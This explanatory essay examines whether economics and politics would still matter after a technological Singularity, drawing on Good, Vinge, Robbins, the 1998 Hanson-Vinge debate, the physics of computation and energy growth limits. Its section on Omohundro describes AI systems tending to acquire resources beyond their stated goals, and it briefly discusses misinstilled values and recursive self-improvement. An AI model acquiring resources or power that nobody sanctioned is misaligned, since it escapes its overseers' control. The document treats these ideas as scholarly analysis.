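# Whether economics and politics remain relevant after a technological Singularity

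## What is a Singularity, and what is in dispute about life after it?

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical future point at which minds far more capable than human ones take over the work of making progress, and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow. Twentieth-century mathematicians and science-fiction writers popularized the idea, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have since argued over whether it will happen. People also disagree about what life would be like afterward. Some hold that even vastly superior minds would have limited matter and energy and would have to choose how to use them, so economics would still apply. Others hold that a Singularity would eliminate money, markets, property and government, or leave them without a purpose.

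### Good's machine and Vinge's Singularity

The British mathematician I. J. Good described how a Singularity could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and its successor could do the same. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

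Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the event its present name. He began speaking of it in the 1980s and set it out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought it would happen when technology created entities with greater than human intelligence, through computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, he argued, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those trials much faster still would be as different from us as we are from other animals, so he expected a sharp break. Vinge described the Singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new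 reality rules". Taken literally, this would rule out economic forecasts along with all others. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

The term predates Vinge. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge suspected that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman minds were essential to a Singularity, and without them he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. By this definition, abundance alone is not a Singularity, because a society could have more goods than it could use while humans still made all its discoveries and decisions.

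Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind much like ours running much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a different quality, and Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. The weak kind is easier for economists to analyze, since a sped-up person presumably still wants the sorts of things that people want. Vinge thought most speculation relied on the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would lead to better guesses about life after the Singularity. Later writers usually say "superintelligence", meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and the word covers both kinds.

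### Why AGI is a weaker condition

Most economic writing of 2025 and 2026 on advanced AI concerns a "post-AGI" economy. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do nearly all the mental work people do. A Singularity is a runaway increase in ability far beyond that level. Economists studying a post-AGI economy typically assume that machines take over the jobs while people still own the machines, buy what they make and elect governments, and then work out what happens to wages, profits and taxes. After a Singularity, every one of those human roles is in doubt. A result about wages after AGI may still hold if it depends on limits that bind any agent, such as the supply of energy, but may not if it depends on people being the owners and voters.

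How long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would last is disputed. Vinge had little doubt that once people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build something more intelligent shortly afterwards. AI researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues polled in 2016 were much less sure, giving a median 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. Recursive self-improvement, a newer name for Good's mechanism, would close the gap. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, explains it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention.

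### Scarcity, economics, institutions and politics

Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, defined economics in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) as the study of human behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". His definition became a standard one. Ends are whatever someone wants to bring about, and means are what they have to do it with, such as time, land, fuel and labour. The definition mentions neither money nor markets, so it covers more than the money, trade and business that many people take economics to mean. One of Robbins's illustrations was an isolated man who trades with nobody but still has an economic problem, because he must divide his time between producing things and enjoying leisure.

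In Robbins's sense, a thing is scarce for someone who has less of it than all their ends could use, so that using it for one end means giving up another. Bad eggs are rarer than good ones, he remarked, but only good eggs are scarce, because people want more of them than there are. The means must also have alternative uses. On Robbins's account, the manna that fell from heaven may have been scarce, but if nobody could exchange it or save it, it gave nobody an economic decision to make. Economic analysis is then the study of choice among competing uses of scarce means, with or without prices. Robbins wrote of *human* behaviour, and applying his definition to machine minds assumes that they too have ends, rank them, and choose accordingly.

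Institutions are the rules and bodies through which people deal with one another, such as money, property, firms, courts and states. They are particular historical arrangements, and societies have managed without several of them. Politics is how a group makes decisions that bind all its members, including the struggle over who decides. It can happen without a state, as when a ship's crew argues over whether to turn back, because the decision binds everyone aboard.

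With the words fixed, the dispute over life after a Singularity separates into four questions:

- Will anything be scarce? The answer depends on physical limits, and on how much the new minds want.
- Will economic analysis apply? It needs scarcity, and also choosers whose choices hang together well enough for someone to study them.
- Will present institutions such as money, markets and property last? They are useful only where there are several parties who need to deal with one another, and only if those parties find nothing better.
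- Will there be politics? That depends on whether more than one party has a say, or wants one, in decisions that bind them all.

A household shows that scarcity and economic choice can exist without prices, markets or money. Suppose two parents have three free hours on a Saturday, which they could spend on a child's homework, on mending the roof or on sleep. Their time is scarce, because an hour spent on the roof is not available for the child. An economist can analyse their choice, and would expect them to shift hours between tasks until no further shift would leave the family better off. Yet nobody in the house charges for an hour, and the parents would face the same choice if money did not exist. The household also has a little politics, because somebody's decision about Saturday binds the rest of the family, and the children may disagree with it.

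Some technologists forecast that money will stop mattering, but that doesn't show that economics will stop mattering too. Similarly, a proof that superintelligent minds must economise on energy would justify answering yes to the first two questions, but it would not be evidence that those minds would honour share certificates or hold elections. Abundance would not settle the question of politics either, because people who agree that there is enough for everyone can still disagree about whose rules they will all live under.

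### The pace of AI progress in late 2026

The question is timely because AI already does part of the work of improving AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that the company's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the difference. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot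 check how METR reached its estimate.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace, and automation of research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. The policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones, and Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had met the threshold, but added that most of the relevant researchers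 at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

A doubling of pace is a long way short of a Singularity. People still direct the research, and AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The doubling would lead to a Singularity if it compounded, with faster research yielding better AI, which makes research faster again. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, calculated that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration does compound (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

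Decisions by companies and governments also affect the pace. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. He also asked for legislation to limit recursive self-improvement, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Vinge predicted in 1993 that such restraint would fail because each advance brings so great an economic and military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. A six-week delay at one company is too small a test to count against his prediction. But the prediction is itself about economics and politics, so on his own account both drive events until the Singularity. The dispute is over what happens to economics and politics afterwards.

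### Doubts that a Singularity will happen

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks a Singularity is unlikely. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) accepts that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level of it, but disputes how fast machine intelligence would grow. Defenders of the hypothesis, such as the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, need it to grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary rapid growth would not get there quickly. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubles every two. Defenders therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold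 by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Growth of that kind tends not to last. World population grew at an exponential or even hyperbolic rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad expects something similar of AI, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014 only by putting in much more money and many more people, while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad also points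 to bottlenecks. His 2022 working paper borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but leave the last tenth unchanged, the whole process runs only ten times faster.

The findings of November 2026 weaken this case but do not refute it. If ideas for better AI were already running short, we would not expect the pace of progress at a leading company to double, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. METR also saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it was not confident of that. But it measured benchmark scores over about a year, while Thorstad's opponents need growth to continue across many orders of magnitude. One doubling of the rate, even if well established, is little evidence that a tenth will follow. Thorstad has also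 softened his wording. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in 2022 but "undersupported" in the published version.

Thorstad's doubts are about how likely a Singularity is and leave open what would follow from one, but they do bear on the first of the four questions. He expects the time needed to obtain physical resources to be one of the things that slow machine intelligence down, and a mind limited by a lack of resources faces scarcity. If he is right, the minds that do arrive will be weaker than Good and Vinge imagined and will have to economise.

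## Can anyone today say how minds far beyond ours would behave?

If Thorstad is wrong and a Singularity does produce the minds that Good and Vinge imagined, then according to Vinge we must discard our models. That would rule out using economics before we considered energy or money, so it matters how well he could support the claim.

### Vinge's opaque wall

In his 1993 essay, Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were the first to feel this problem. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out specifically what technology may do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed superhuman beings millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Vinge was blunter in *Singular Visionary* (1995), Kevin Kelly's interview with him for Wired, where he explained that he called the event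 a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

He supported this mainly by comparing us to animals. He often said that a goldfish could not understand an interview, and he told Reason magazine that events after a Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. If the comparison holds, our theories about the new minds, including economics, deserve about as much trust as a goldfish's theories about us.

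Vinge expected minds far beyond ours to communicate at much higher bandwidths than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to fit the problem at hand. He thought our ideas of good and evil would not fit that era because they are based on isolated minds that stay the same and exchange little information. He was writing about ethics, but economists usually assume separate individuals with settled wants, and that assumption may fail too.

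Vinge describes a wall that blocks our view of the future, but in the same essay he forecasts that a post-human world would still have plenty of niches for minds of roughly human ability. These minds would run devices or handle the lower functions of larger minds, and some might only process signals. This is close to an economic prediction, because it makes most sense if a great mind has better uses for its capacity than routine work and so delegates that work to smaller minds.

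### The 1998 debate

Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The two prominent economists Hanson invited, Hal Varian and Brad DeLong, did not comment. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) then continued the argument for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would carry humanity past its natural limits. Vinge noticed that the most frequent complaint this time was about unknowability, whereas he was used to hearing that human-level machine minds were impossible.

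Hanson's own comment criticized the goldfish analogy for assuming that intelligence is a single scale on which no creature can understand those far above it. He thought the sciences of mind showed nothing so simple. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions, and theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Our ancestors moved from the restricted kind to the general kind when they acquired general language. A goldfish does not understand us because it seems unable to understand anything abstractly, so its failure is little evidence about whether one mind capable of abstract thought could understand another. Hanson added that some quite stupid computer programs could take in almost anything if somebody explained it in enough detail. He thought that whether one mind can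 grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all, and on how much it knows about minds.

An explanation "in enough detail" might take ten thousand years to read, which would help nobody. Hanson answered that individuals have limits but humanity as a whole does not, since groups already understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, compared the gap between us and superhuman minds to that between an old computer and a new one with more memory and a faster processor. He thought a broad-minded person could understand anything such a mind did, given time and data. But he accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster might swamp us, and that some ideas might be too big for our memories to hold. Even if he is right, people might be unable to follow events as they happen, but general forecasts of the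 kind economists make don't require that.

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found something like Hanson's view increasingly plausible. He described a creature much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Its lower levels would coordinate vast amounts of information, while the top level, which made the decisions, might be no deeper than a person. Our own minds work somewhat like this, because most of their activity is unconscious. An outsider might understand what such a creature wanted and what it gave up to get it, but have no hope of following how it worked out the means.

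Large organisations offer a rough precedent, since economists study aircraft makers without knowing how to design a wing. In the email discussion, Sullivan remarked that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that a chief executive's decisions rest on more prior processing than one person could do. The precedent is imperfect because people staff these firms, and economists know roughly what people want.

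Hal Finney, a cryptographer, argued that we might reach some simple and correct conclusions about superhuman minds even if most of their thinking were beyond us. He compared our position to that of insects, which probably understand nothing but have evolved a working model of the parts of the world that matter to them. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, and because some people catch butterflies, avoiding humans helps it too. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without predicting most of what we do.

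Finney showed that a simple mind can predict a far greater one in some respects, but those may not be the respects its survival depends on. A butterfly that keeps its distance from people cannot foresee that they will plough up its meadow. Its model of people is also the product of countless generations in which insects with worse models died, whereas people facing a Singularity may get only one try.

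Bostrom, who also commented, thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition of a Singularity. This is a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the world afterwards is impossible to get, not just that we have little of it. Anyone convinced of it would have no reason to try to bring a Singularity about in a desirable way, because they could not tell which present actions would lead to better results. This does not prove the claim false, but it is hard to act consistently with it, and Vinge did not. His 1993 essay urged people to use their freedom to set initial conditions that would make events less hostile to them, which is useless advice to someone who can foresee nothing.

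Bostrom then offered predictions of his own:

- A superintelligence would start colonising space in every direction, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If there were several independent agents in competition, considerations of economic rationality would make some aspects of their behaviour predictable.
- A superintelligence would keep the basic values its makers gave it and reshape the world to suit them, so a forecaster should ask what those makers will value.

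The last prediction fails if the makers accidentally instil the wrong values. Bostrom allowed for this serious mistake in 1998, but it looks like a bigger exception now because nobody has yet found a reliable way to give an AI system exactly the values its builders intend. He added that even if people knew the values, they might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them, or to imagine what living in that world would be like.

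The physicist Michael Nielsen took prediction to mean giving some futures higher odds than others, and he found it ridiculous to say that we could not do this for a world run by AI. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. The easiest futures to exclude are those that the laws of physics forbid, such as ones with faster-than-light signalling. Mathematics excludes others. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of evaluating a logic circuit from a compressed description that can stand for an enormously larger circuit. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently, however clever its programmer.

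People can also discover the limits of a technology long before anybody builds it. In 1982 two groups of physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge once suggested that after a Singularity any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and its success could be measured, but he later agreed that Nielsen had good examples of clear goals that were not.

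Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading writer on the dangers of AI, was then the most radical of the thirteen. He argued that our ordinary expectations ultimately rest on evolution, human-scale physics, or game theory as mortals play it, and that none of these would survive. Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer, thought nearly the opposite, that game theory and the laws of physics might be the only parts of our experience that could still guide us. Yudkowsky mostly asked questions about game theory, such as whether there would be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent. These are good questions because if the answer to each is yes, much of game theory and economics applies again. Answering them does not require us to think as a superintelligence would, though physics alone can settle only the question about resources.

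### How far Vinge retreated

During the debate Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that these claims did not specify or restrict what the post-human world would be like, and that he enjoyed speculating about it. Hanson gave up, writing that he had assumed Vinge had a concept definite enough to hold a discussion together, but that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but Hanson found him unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

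The complaint is fair, because "less understandable" is a comparison without a scale, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. But the retreat to this weaker claim matters a good deal for economics. If the world after a Singularity is merely harder to understand, people can still apply economic theory to it and expect larger errors. Vinge's explanation of the word "Singularity" supports this reading. He took it from general relativity and mathematical modelling, where it marks the point at which a smooth, simple model fails and people have to look for a more complicated description.

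Vinge never entirely abandoned the stronger view. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after his death, includes a 2008 conversation in which he said he leaned further than most people toward the view that we can't see past the event. He granted that this might not matter if people became smarter along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same point to him in 1982, saying that he intended to "ride that curve" and expected the change to look smooth from the inside. On the email list in 1998, Vinge had questioned whether someone who did this would still be the same person at the end, since a child is not simply an improved embryo. In any case, people who became smarter would understand the new world only when they reached it, which doesn't help anyone describe it today.

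### Predicting the result without the moves

Later writers have made the idea of partial prediction more exact. Chess is the standard example. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its moves unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who writes a program that plays better than any human gives up the ability to predict its moves. Yet the stronger the program, the surer they can be that it will win. *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after Vinge and rejects the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence*. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict the car's next turn, but he can predict that it will end up at the airport.

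Many economic predictions are of this kind. An economist can predict that an airline will burn less fuel when fuel prices rise without knowing whether it will fly more slowly, buy newer aircraft or drop routes. A much smarter airline would find savings the economist never thought of, making the prediction even safer. But the prediction depends on knowing that the airline wants to keep its costs down, just as the chess prediction depends on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. We can predict much less about a mind whose goals we don't know, though we could still expect it to avoid waste in pursuing them if its choices are consistent and its resources are limited.

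Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in December 2008. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's analyses were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper and more numerous, when the important question was what would happen once somebody redesigned the minds inside. Hanson defended the use of economic models in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, remarking that economists hear complaints from many kinds of people whose beliefs their analyses contradict, from supporters of rent control to believers in the gold standard. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against forecasts that rely on specifically human preferences, such as how people divide their time between work and leisure, and weaker against forecasts that assume only consistent choice under limits.

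In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2022) argues that machines may fit economic theory better than people do. Economists and AI researchers share a model of the rational agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will act as if maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The proof applies to any such agent, human or not, however clever it is. Real people often break the conditions. AI systems have fewer of our biases and can correct the ones they find, so Naudé expects them to move closer to the model.

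They would not match it perfectly, because thinking takes computation and no computer has an unlimited supply. Naudé expresses the cost with a formula from earlier work by Leibfried and Braun. In effect, the agent picks the way of choosing that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1 − λ) × expected utility − λ × D(p‖p₀)

Here p₀ is the set of probabilities with which the agent would choose each option before thinking, and p is the set after thinking. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from p₀ and represents the computation used. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily that computation counts against the benefit of a better choice. If λ were zero, the agent would choose perfectly. The higher λ is, the closer the agent stays to p₀. A vastly better computer would lower λ but not to zero, so even a superintelligence would have to decide which problems to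 think about, and its thinking would be what Robbins called a scarce means with alternative uses.

Naudé notes, however, that expected-utility theory works best in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where an agent can list the possible outcomes and their probabilities in advance. Naudé takes this as a reason to think that AI systems built on the theory will stay narrow and pose little danger of a Singularity. If that is right, the machines that fit the theory best are the least like a superintelligence, and economists should be wary of applying it to a mind that operates far beyond any such list. Naudé also called a Singularity "still science fiction", but did not think this excused economists from studying it.

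Institutions are the hardest thing to forecast. Nielsen was confident about physics and mathematics but unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, since this is very difficult to forecast even for one's own society. Unlike the limit on the speed of light, money and property depend on there being several parties. Bostrom's appeal to economic rationality also depends on this, and he suspected that there might be only one.

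## Would physical resources still be scarce?

Michael Nielsen thought physics and mathematics were the safest grounds for predicting a world run by AI. The main argument that scarcity would outlast a Singularity relies on physics. It has four steps:

1. Pursuing any goal in the physical world takes matter, energy, space and time.
2. By any given date, a mind can reach only a finite amount of each.
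3. Some minds will have goals that more resources would always serve better.
4. Those minds cannot do everything they would like to do, so whatever they spend on one end costs them another.

Physical resources would still be scarce in Robbins's sense, even for a much more intelligent mind. Such a mind would get more out of each unit of energy and might find supplies that others overlook. But nothing travels faster than light, so it could reach only a limited amount by any given date, even in an infinite universe. The conclusion also assumes that the mind's goals would require more than it could reach. This is easier to doubt, since a mind that wanted very little might never have to choose between its goals.

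### Why almost any goal takes resources

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. This argument is the standard reason for expecting very different minds to want more resources. In a talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work), and said that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

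*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Nobody has given it an interest in money or hardware, but it has a reason to want both, because faster computers would help it find better moves and money would pay for chess books and tutors. The same reasoning applies to a machine that proves theorems or cures diseases.

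Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", such a system should also divide each resource so that one more unit would add the same expected utility in every part of the system. If extra computing power would win the robot more games when used to search for moves than to study old matches, the robot should shift power to the search until the difference disappears. The parents in the Saturday example do the same with their three hours.

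Omohundro partly acknowledged the limits of his argument. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a system will act on unless something in its design opposes it. An engineer could build a mind with a modest goal, or one that aims to use as little energy as possible. He also assumed that the mind pursues its goals consistently, like the rational agent of economic theory. But he needed no assumption about human psychology, so Yudkowsky's complaint about black boxes that resemble people does not apply.

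*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues that minds that value activities rather than results would need resources too, because any activity with a discernible effect changes something in the world, and that takes resources.

### The physics of thinking

A machine mind would use much of its energy to compute, and physicists know a good deal about what computing must cost. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, releases heat of at least

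k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second at room temperature and a hundred times as many at the temperature of deep space. Those numbers are enormous but finite.

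A computer could avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. Seth Lloyd of MIT explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that erasing a bit releases heat because the bit's information moves into the random motion of molecules. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 loses no information, since the result shows what the starting value was, so this step need not release heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could carry out any computation using only reversible steps like this one.

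In principle, then, a mind could think without erasing information, and so avoid the energy use that Landauer's principle requires, but in practice it would have to erase some. Sandberg and colleagues point out that clearing memory for reuse and correcting errors are both irreversible. Every computer makes some errors, and a mind that wants to last has to fix them.

Lloyd also calculated the maximum speed of a computer. Quantum mechanics allows a system with average energy E to perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. It would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and Lloyd doubted that anyone could build one. A kilogram of ordinary matter, storing a bit on each atomic nucleus, might perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

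Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the maximum total speed, because each one then has less energy and runs more slowly. Energy used for one calculation is therefore unavailable for another. Lloyd's extreme one-kilogram computer would also need outside power to remove its errors. At full speed, even with only one error in every ten billion operations, it would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

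Distance matters as well, because a signal would take about ten billion times as long to cross Lloyd's computer as one of its bits would take to flip. Minds that think quickly would value places close to the rest of the system, and only so much can fit there.

Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit falls as the surroundings get colder, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that waiting until the universe had nearly stopped cooling, in about 1.4 trillion years, would let a civilization perform about 10³⁰ times as many erasures with the same energy. They suggested that alien civilizations may be invisible to us because they are asleep, saving their energy until then. The universe will stop cooling slightly above absolute zero, so a civilization with finite resources could perform only a finite number of erasures, however long it waited.

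*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) disputes that a civilization would need to wait for the universe to cool. It could isolate part of its surroundings, let everything outside cool further, and use the temperature difference to power more bit erasures. It could repeat this with fresh matter, and would have a reason to wait only once it had taken over all the matter within reach. On this view even cold, inert gas is useful, so a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible has a reason to take all the matter it can. The two papers disagree about when to use energy, which is an economic question.

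### How soon growth would reach the limits

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times greater, but energy use would match it after 44 doublings. If energy use doubled every fifteen years, somewhat faster than the world economy grows now, this would take about 660 years. If it doubled every month, roughly the pace Hanson has forecast for an economy of machine minds, it would take less than four years.

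Expanding to other stars postpones the limit by less than one might expect. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated that the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars and that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could eventually reach about 4 billion galaxies. The table treats every star as equal to the Sun and every galaxy as equal to the Milky Way. This is crude, but an error by a factor of a thousand would change each total by only about ten doublings.

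| Energy supply | Power in watts | Doublings from today | At one per 15 years | At one per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that strikes the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 195 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44 | 660 years | 3.7 years |
| The Milky Way | 9.5 × 10³⁷ | 82 | 1,230 years | 6.8 years |
| 4 billion galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 114 | 1,710 years | 9.5 years |

The calculation assumes that energy use grows in step with output, but rising efficiency would let output grow faster than energy use for a while. A thousandfold gain in efficiency, however, would allow only ten extra doublings of output, which would take 150 years at the slower pace and ten months at the faster one. Even the 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting for the universe to cool would allow only about a hundred doublings, and the wait would be more than a trillion years.

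The value of output might also keep growing after energy use had stopped growing, if people or machines came to value what they make more and more highly without using more energy to make it. Each joule would then produce more value, so more would be lost by wasting one. Energy could therefore stay scarce even in an economy that never stopped growing.

Building the equipment to catch the Sun's light might take only a few decades, but an economy that doubled every month would want all that power within four years. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined machines taking the planet Mercury apart and turning it into a swarm of thin mirrors around the Sun. The machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, and each batch of mirrors would power the digging for the next. The planet would be gone in about 31 years, with most of the digging in the last four, assuming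 machines could do all the work. A monthly-doubling economy would be short of energy almost from the start, since it could not build collectors fast enough.

The speed of light is a harder obstacle. If settlers spread out from the Sun in every direction at that speed, after t years they will have reached everything within t light years. The volume of that sphere grows with the cube of t, so it doubles when t increases by about 26%. That takes 26 years if they have been travelling for 100 years, but 260,000 years if they have been travelling for a million.

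An economy with a fixed doubling time does not slow down like this. After about four months, long before anyone had reached the nearest star, the settled region would be growing more slowly than an economy that doubled every month. After about 65 years, it would be growing more slowly than one that doubled every fifteen years. Assuming growth with the cube of time is also optimistic, because the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc. Once settlers had filled its thickness, the number of stars they could reach would grow only with the square of time.

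The expansion could not go on forever either. Ord (2021), a philosopher then at Oxford, calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that nothing leaving Earth today can reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the space in between is expanding too fast. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can see lie within that distance. In about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others. These calculations rely on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space accelerates, and Ord warns that this is not settled science. If the model is wrong, there may be no final boundary, but settlers still couldn't travel faster than light, so exponential growth would eventually outpace their expansion.

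### Competition for empty space

Settling other galaxies might take little energy if the machines sent there were light. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined launching small machines that could build copies of themselves from the material they found on arrival. If each weighed 30 grams, six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send them to every galaxy within reach. At 500 tons each, the upper limit Armstrong and Sandberg took from a 1980 design, the machines would need between about 750 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output, depending on the type of rocket.

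Cheap launches would not make galaxies plentiful, because the number within reach is limited and shrinking. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. A civilization could therefore spend centuries deciding what to do and lose almost nothing, unless someone else might reach the galaxies first.

Hanson, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), worked out what such a race might do to the people in it. He assumed that nobody could enforce property rights in empty star systems, so that each went to whoever arrived first. He also assumed that colonies would act independently, with varied preferences, for long enough that the fastest came to dominate the frontier. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" toward new systems. In simplified form, the number of seeds that arrive safely is

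G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is what the colony has to spend on seeds, C is the cost of one seed, and A is how many it must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose G, the average number of successors per colony, is greater than 1 at the very front. Some colonists could then launch a little earlier or aim a little farther. They would have fewer surviving offspring but still enough to multiply, and they would pull ahead of everyone else. The front keeps speeding up as long as anyone can do this. Its speed settles only when G equals 1 and nobody can go faster without dying out. Each colony then has just one successor on average, however rich its star system, because it has used all its other resources to get ahead.

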